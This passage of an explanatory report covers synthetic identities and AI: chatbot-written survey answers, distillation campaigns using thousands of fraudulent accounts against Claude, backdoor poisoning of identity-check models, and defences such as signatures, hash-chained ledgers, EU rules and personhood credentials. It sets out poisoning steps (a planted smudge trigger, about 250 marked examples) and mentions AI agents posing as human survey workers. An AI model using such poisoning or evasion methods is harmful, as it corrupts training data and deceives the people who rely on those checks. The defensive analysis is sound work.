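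The preprints used different tests and covered different platforms, which may explain part of the gap. The preprint with the lower figures also chose participants with high approval ratings, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* Prolific paid for that research and employs two of the researchers. In trials, Prolific's detector caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. But the 125 came from only five AI systems, and possibly none of them was set up to evade that detector. Westwood declined to take part and objects that outsiders can't test the detector.

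Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that passing one survey is much easier than remaining undetected on a platform. An automated worker would need an account with a believable history and, over hundreds of surveys, would have to avoid resembling other accounts run by the same program. They also criticize Westwood for not releasing the program's code. One of them works for the survey platform Prolific and another used to advise it, but the distinction is fair, and it applies to AI raters too.

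The argument depends on how hard it is to get an account. CloudResearch, another recruitment platform, requires a government ID and a matching selfie, and says an AI agent would need a stolen identity or a compromised account to get in. AlgorithmWatch found people offering Prolific and Outlier accounts on Facebook. Someone who rents a verified account could let a program do the work. CloudResearch says it has already detected genuine AI agents, though they made up less than 0.1% of its traffic.

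For now, real people who paste their tasks into a chatbot are probably the larger problem. Of the 100 experienced researchers in the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 44 had seen answers that they believed a language model had written. Most of the 44 had taken precautions, such as warnings, attention checks or disabling copy and paste. This doesn't show that the precautions fail, because researchers whose precautions worked would have had nothing to report. (Nine of the 155 admitted using AI to fill in the survey about AI.)

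A developer who trains a model on such answers may believe it is learning human preferences when it is learning another model's. These answers can't be detected reliably, and workers are harmed when researchers make mistakes. Of the 44 researchers, 17 had rejected submissions and 17 had blocked workers, often because of a suspicious writing style or a fast completion time, though some of those workers may simply have been fluent and quick.

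### Accounts that copy a model

The largest observed use of false accounts against AI companies is to copy their models through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. Developers distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but most forbid competitors from doing so, and some don't sell to certain countries at all. A competitor can get around both restrictions by using accounts under other names.

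Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them, Moonshot AI for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. The companies mostly sought Claude's skills in coding, reasoning and using software tools. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, to use the grades as the reward in training its own model.

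The companies got access through resellers that run large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with other customers' ordinary requests. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic told two US senators that people linked to Alibaba had used about 25,000 false accounts for 28.8 million exchanges in a later, larger campaign between 22 April and 5 June 2026, according to the Taiwanese news report *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (台灣產經新聞網, 2026). That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, which is no more than a busy programmer might need. Limits on individual accounts tight enough to stop such a campaign would therefore affect many ordinary customers first.

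By September, Anthropic had attributed distillation campaigns against Claude to seven Chinese companies, with one campaign involving 151 million exchanges, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). The methods included using stolen credit cards and access keys.

These figures come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the matter, and the three companies it first accused hadn't replied when Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* appeared. But the NSA, CISA and FBI have since made the same accusation against six companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). Anthropic's head of threat intelligence told Fox News that the gains from copying were substantial but that the company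 couldn't measure them precisely. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* adds that many people accuse the American developers of training on other people's work without permission.

Some of the "fraudulent" accounts may have used real people's details or belonged to resellers' shell companies, rather than relying on invented identities. Anthropic hasn't published a breakdown.

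### Should AI companies check their customers' identities?

Anthropic's main defence is to look for accounts that behave alike. A single prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of variations on it from hundreds of accounts suggest coordination. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent synchronised requests. This defence works even when each invented identity looks convincing, because it relies on connections between accounts.

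However, it requires close monitoring of every customer. Anthropic says it traced some accounts to individual researchers at DeepSeek and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The same technique could identify a customer who has a good reason to stay anonymous.

Anthropic has also tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because fraudsters used these routes most often. This makes access harder for students and small companies, the people these programmes are meant to help. Checking everyone's identity would affect far more people. In the US government trial of remote identity checks, the median system turned away 15% of genuine users. At that rate, an AI company with a million genuine new customers would have to refuse 150,000 of them or review their cases by hand.

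Identity checks would raise the cost of copying a model but might not stop it. Complete synthetic identities sell for as little as $200, so 25,000 would cost about $5 million. That would deter a lone attacker who wanted extra votes, but probably not a large company trying to save the cost of developing a leading model. Some companies don't need false identities. According to the Financial Times, cited in the Taiwanese report, OpenAI and Google legally supply Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, although Anthropic refuses such customers.

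Anthropic is also developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers. The US agencies report that the copiers already test the answers they collect for such countermeasures. This reverses the usual roles in data poisoning, since the developer alters data to spoil someone else's training and the copier tries to filter it.

### Poisoning the identity checks themselves

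The software that checks faces and documents also learns from examples, so it could be poisoned. Experiments on other image classifiers, such as those in BadNets, suggest this risk. If a document checker learned that a certain mark means "genuine", a fraudster could put the mark on every forgery.

Fraudsters could use invented customers to poison a model's training data. Suppose a firm retrains its identity checker each year on past applications and labels an application genuine if the account has caused no trouble. A fraudster opens accounts with forged licences that all have the same faint smudge, then keeps the accounts in good order. The firm would label the forgeries genuine and train on them. Tran and colleagues needed only 250 marked pictures to plant a backdoor in their image classifier. If the firm's existing checker accepted a quarter of the forgeries, the fraudster would need about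 1,000 applications to get 250 into the data.

This would probably be harder than the arithmetic suggests. A network learns to rely on a trigger when nothing else in the picture explains the label. Forgeries that have already passed the check tend to look genuine, so the smudge would add little. The fraudster would do better with crude forgeries that a human reviewer had let through, because little else in those images would explain the "genuine" label. Even without a deliberate trigger, every synthetic identity that a firm fails to catch becomes a mislabelled example for its next model.

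A firm can limit this by training only on documents that the issuing agency has confirmed, rather than treating an account's lack of suspicious activity as proof that its documents are real. Before each retraining, it could also search for clusters of unusually similar applications, as the system that found 276 forged Canadian IDs did. Both defences require the firm to keep or share more information about its customers. It would also need the original pictures to investigate a suspected backdoor, but if it keeps years of faces and licences, thieves could steal them and use them to fabricate more people. Deleting the pictures promptly protects customers but leaves less evidence of poisoning.

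Many banks buy their checking software from a supplier, so they can't inspect the training data. A supplier could plant the kind of undetectable backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues describe. Even if a forged licence passed, the data lookup could still catch the invented person.

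## Can proof of origin do what inspection cannot?

Filters, fraud detectors and human reviewers look for faults, so they fail when a fake has none they can recognise. A developer or a bank can also ask for proof, usually a digital signature, of where a dataset, licence or photograph came from. A forger can't supply that proof by making a better-looking fake, and would have to steal it or deceive whoever issues it.

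### What a digital signature proves

A signer has two mathematically related keys, a private one that nobody else should have and a public one that anyone can look up. To sign a file, the signer's software computes the file's hash and combines it with the private key to produce a signature. The public key lets anyone check that signature, but not produce a valid one for another file.

This example of RSA, a long-established method, uses unrealistically small numbers. Suppose the file's hash is 5, the private key is 7 and the public key is the pair (33, 3). "Mod 33" means the remainder after dividing by 33.

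signing: 5⁷ mod 33 = 14

checking: 14³ mod 33 = 5

The signature is 14, and the check gives back the file's hash, 5. If someone alters the file so that its hash becomes 6, the check still gives 5, and the mismatch exposes the change. Anyone could work out this private key, because 33 is easy to factor into 3 × 11. Real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, which are extremely hard to factor.

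A valid signature shows that a file hasn't changed since someone signed it with a particular private key, but not that the contents are true or that the key's rightful owner used it. The person checking the signature also needs a trustworthy list of who owns each public key.

A digital signature is secure only if the mathematics behind it is. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, but said the US government's new post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers, were unaffected. New methods can also fail. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed for the post-quantum era, although no working system was at risk. Anyone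 who keeps signed records for years therefore needs a way to sign them again with a new method before the old one fails.

### Signed records for training data

The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) applies these tools to training data. The agency published this guidance with CISA, the FBI and cybersecurity agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It recommends that publishers attach a hash to every item in a dataset and sign the original version, and that anyone who later changes the data sign the revision. Developers should record the changes in a ledger that allows new entries but no edits to old ones. A common way to build one is to include the previous entry's hash in each new entry:

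hash of entry n = H(record n, hash of entry n − 1)

Secretly changing entry 40 would change its hash and the hash of every later entry. Anyone who had saved the latest hash before the change would notice. If the database fails its certificate check before a training run, the guidance advises developers to stop and audit the whole database.

These measures would stop attacks that use lapsed domains and also help with pictures that have changed for innocent reasons. A developer that stores its own copies can log each crop or resize as a new entry, so there is a record of why the hash changed.

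They do much less for crawled web pages, which have no trusted original to hash. The guidance suggests accepting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. If a similar rule required each planted comment to appear on ten sites, an attacker would need about 63,000 comments instead of the 6,300 that might otherwise get 250 poisoned documents into a training set. But most original writing appears on only one site, so the rule would also discard most of the text a language model needs. The agencies advise organisations that can't check crawled data properly not to use it until some kind of trust infrastructure exists.

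They also recommend adding clean data so that the model "forgets" a small number of poisoned examples. But five months later, the 250-document study found that extra clean text made little difference to a backdoor.

An accurate record of origin also doesn't guarantee that the data is safe. A firm could use a model with a hidden preference to write a fine-tuning dataset, then sign it and document every step accurately. The hashes would match, but the preference would still pass to a model trained on the data, as such preferences did despite most of the filters researchers tested. The guidance also asks suppliers to certify that their data contains no known compromised material, but a supplier who hasn't detected the poison can certify this in good faith.

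Records are more useful for deciding whom to trust and for cleaning up afterwards. Suppose the firm with the cooking assistant discovers the "copper teapot" backdoor and has a signed record of who submitted each of its 20,000 examples. It can delete everything from the volunteer who planted it, including examples with triggers it hasn't found. Without the record, it can remove only the examples it recognises. But if the volunteer had sent 100 examples from 100 invented accounts, each record would name a different fictitious person, so tracing one example wouldn't lead the firm to the others.

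### What European law will require

The EU's AI Act will make some of this record-keeping compulsory for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software for choosing job applicants. The current text of *Article 10* requires developers to have suitable practices for managing how they collect data and where it comes from. *Article 15* names data poisoning and requires measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to it. Neither article mentions signatures or hashes.

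The duties don't apply yet. Under a regulation the European Union adopted in July 2026, they start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Systems on the market before then are exempt unless their makers significantly change the design, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A company could therefore release a recruitment system in November 2027 and keep selling it without meeting either article.

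General-purpose language models aren't automatically high-risk. Their developers publish summaries of training content, such as those from OpenAI and Anthropic, that describe the kinds of sources used but don't let an outsider trace a particular document.

### Government records and passport chips

The simplest proof of a person's origin is a match with government records, such as the Social Security Administration's check of a name, birth date and number. This is a strong defence against the classic synthetic identity, because no official record links a stolen number to an invented name, but it does little against identity theft, because a thief who has all three real details will pass. The check can also reject honest people whose records are out of date. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) notes that Americans who change their name have to tell many separate agencies.

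The chip in a modern passport stores the holder's details and portrait with the issuing state's signature, so a bank can check the signature and then compare the portrait with a selfie. A fraudster can print a generated face on a forged passport but can't get the state to sign it. Das and colleagues note that the bank needs a way to read the chip, which rules out this method for many remote checks. They also note that a criminal can relay messages between the bank and a genuine chip somewhere else.

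Chips therefore push fraudsters from inventing people towards impersonation, which requires a real person's passport and a way to fool the face match. Fraudsters could also use false papers to get a genuine passport, and the chip check would then confirm the false identity.

### Digital wallets

A mobile driving licence moves the signed record onto a phone. The EU's digital identity wallet is meant to hold many such documents. Legal 500's *European Digital Identity Wallets* (2026) explains that every member state must offer at least one wallet by 24 December 2026 and certain private companies must accept the wallets a year later.

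A wallet can prove one fact, such as that the user is over 18, without revealing the rest. In a common method, the issuer attaches a random number to each fact, hashes the two together and signs the list of hashes. The user then reveals only the relevant fact and its random number. If the hashes didn't include random numbers, a shop could discover a hidden birth date by hashing every possible date, since a century has only about 36,500.

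However, the signature can act as a unique identifier. Biometric Update's *Germany's EUDI Wallet push highlights Europe's implementation gap* describes a study for Germany's national consumer federation, which warned that services could pool the signed credentials they receive and link one person's activity across them. Issuing each user many single-use credentials would make this harder, although an issuer that kept copies could still recognise them.

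The wallets are also late. El Español's *La cartera de identidad digital europea no llegará por Navidad* (2026) reported in October that only Italy, Greece and Denmark said they were ready to launch by the deadline. Six countries had a test version, 17 were still working on theirs and Bulgaria said it would miss the date. A month earlier, Biometric Update's *EUDI Wallet deadline nears as Europe’s rollout picture remains uneven* named Italy, France and Finland as the furthest along and reported that Sweden didn't expect a release before 2028. Only Italy is on both lists, probably because countries mean different things by "ready".

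Wallets from different countries also have to work with each other's services. Biometric Update's *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets* describes a test event in late 2025 at which 74% of 570 tests between participants' systems succeeded, but only 44% of 101 tests against the EU's reference software did. These results are a year old, and compatibility may have improved since. In November 2026, Biometric Update's *EUDI Wallets on track for uneven launch and hesitant relying parties* reported that no national wallet was yet on the Commission's list of certified products, and one expert thought meeting all the formal requirements could take until late 2027. Until a wallet is certified, a bank has no official confirmation that it is secure enough to rely on.

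### One person, one credential

A bank has to know its customer's name, but an AI developer collecting votes on a chatbot's answers mainly needs to know that 200 votes didn't come from one person. Adler and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Microsoft and several universities, propose a personhood credential for this purpose. It proves that the user is a real person without revealing which one.

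They set two requirements. An issuer must give each person at most one credential, and nobody should be able to trace how the holder uses it or link the holder's accounts at different services, even if the services and the issuer share everything they know. In a simplified version, the user's phone holds a secret number k and calculates a separate pseudonym for each service:

pseudonym = H(k, name of service)

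The same person always gets the same pseudonym at one service, so the service can spot a second sign-up or a return after a ban. At another service the pseudonym is completely different, and nobody can work out k from either one. The phone also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that k belongs to a valid credential without revealing either.

An attacker who needed 40 accounts to get around a limit on votes would now need 40 real people. A network of 25,000 accounts, like those that AI companies accuse their rivals of using, would need 25,000 people. If the developer accepts several issuers, one person could get a credential from each and open several accounts. With five issuers, eight people could open all 40 accounts.

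The credential shows only that a real person signed up. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that the holder could hand the account to an AI agent, and that criminals could steal or buy credentials. People already rent out verified accounts on platforms where workers train AI. If holders rented out credentials for $50 each, 25,000 would cost $1.25 million, a quarter of what the same number of synthetic identities would cost at $200 each. Holders might charge more, because if a service banned their pseudonym, they couldn't rejoin with the same credential.

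Issuers must decide how easy to make it to replace a lost or stolen credential. Easy replacement makes theft less profitable, because the owner can quickly cancel the stolen credential, but people could also sell their credential, report it lost and get another. If replacement is hard, someone who loses a phone may also lose access to important services.

Small-scale versions exist. The largest, Worldcoin, had announced 6 million sign-ups by July 2024, and Proof of Humanity had about 17,000 members in 2022. British Columbia's government issues a similar credential. Adler and colleagues didn't check whether any of the private systems meets their two requirements. They disclose that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, co-founded the company behind Worldcoin, and say the paper doesn't endorse it.

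### Signed pictures

C2PA is an industry standard for signing pictures, video and sound. A camera or app signs a picture when taking it, and editing software adds a signed entry for each change. Adler and colleagues give the example of Truepic, a phone app whose photographs carry proof that nobody has altered them. Such a record could help a bank against injection attacks, because a generated image that never passed through a camera should have no valid camera signature.

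Signed provenance metadata doesn't help when the camera photographs a printed forgery, because the signature would correctly record a genuine photograph of a fake card. The NSA's guidance similarly says that this metadata gives context but can't establish whether the content is true.

Signed records are also easy to lose. When a website resizes or recompresses a picture, the signature no longer matches unless the website signs the new version, so a missing record is weak evidence that a picture is fake. If 2% of genuine pictures had a signed record and no fakes did, a missing record would raise the odds that a picture is fake by only about 2% (1 ÷ 0.98 ≈ 1.02).

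The EU is also trying to get AI companies to label what their systems generate. According to the law firm Cobalt, the AI Act's transparency duties took effect on 2 August 2026, and a voluntary code covers how to mark AI-generated content. The July regulation gave companies with generators already on the market until 2 December to comply. The marks should help developers keep AI-generated pictures out of training data and help banks reject some generated faces, but a forger can avoid them by running an open model and leaving the mark out.

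### Who is left out, and who has to be trusted

About 850 million people have no official identity document, according to figures that Adler and colleagues cite, and 3.3 billion have no official digital identity they can use online. Refugees may struggle to get or keep either. If AI platforms required a credential, many of these people would lose access to work and services, although they are no more likely than anyone else to poison data or commit fraud.

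The EU has made its wallet voluntary, and people who don't use one must not be disadvantaged. This protects them, but it also keeps the older identity checks available, and fraudsters will choose those. A voluntary wallet could still make inspection work better. In the earlier example, a bank had 100,000 applicants, 100 of them fakes, and only 7% of its refusals were correct. If 90,000 genuine applicants used a wallet, the other 10,000 would include all 100 fakes. The same software would refuse 75 fakes and 99 genuine people, so about 43% of refusals would be correct. The bank could then review all 174 cases by hand. But the people it wrongly refused or delayed would all be people without a wallet.

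Surveillance is a risk even when the cryptography works. A record-matching service can tell the agency which bank a person is applying to. Personhood credentials avoid that disclosure, but Adler and colleagues point out that websites can still track people by other means, and that the fear of being watched may be enough to stop people from speaking freely. A dishonest service could also ask users to upload a passport to "renew" a credential that never required one.

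All these systems depend on the issuer being honest. A government could deny credentials to its critics, or issue valid ones to people who don't exist. If a state with 10 million people created 25,000 extra personhood credentials, its total would rise by 0.25%, too little to stand out in a comparison with its census. The privacy protections would make the false credentials harder to find, because nobody could trace how they were used. North Korea already helps its workers get jobs under false names, and a government willing to do that could also sign false credentials for them. A service could refuse credentials from an issuer it distrusted, but this would shut out every honest person who had no other credential.
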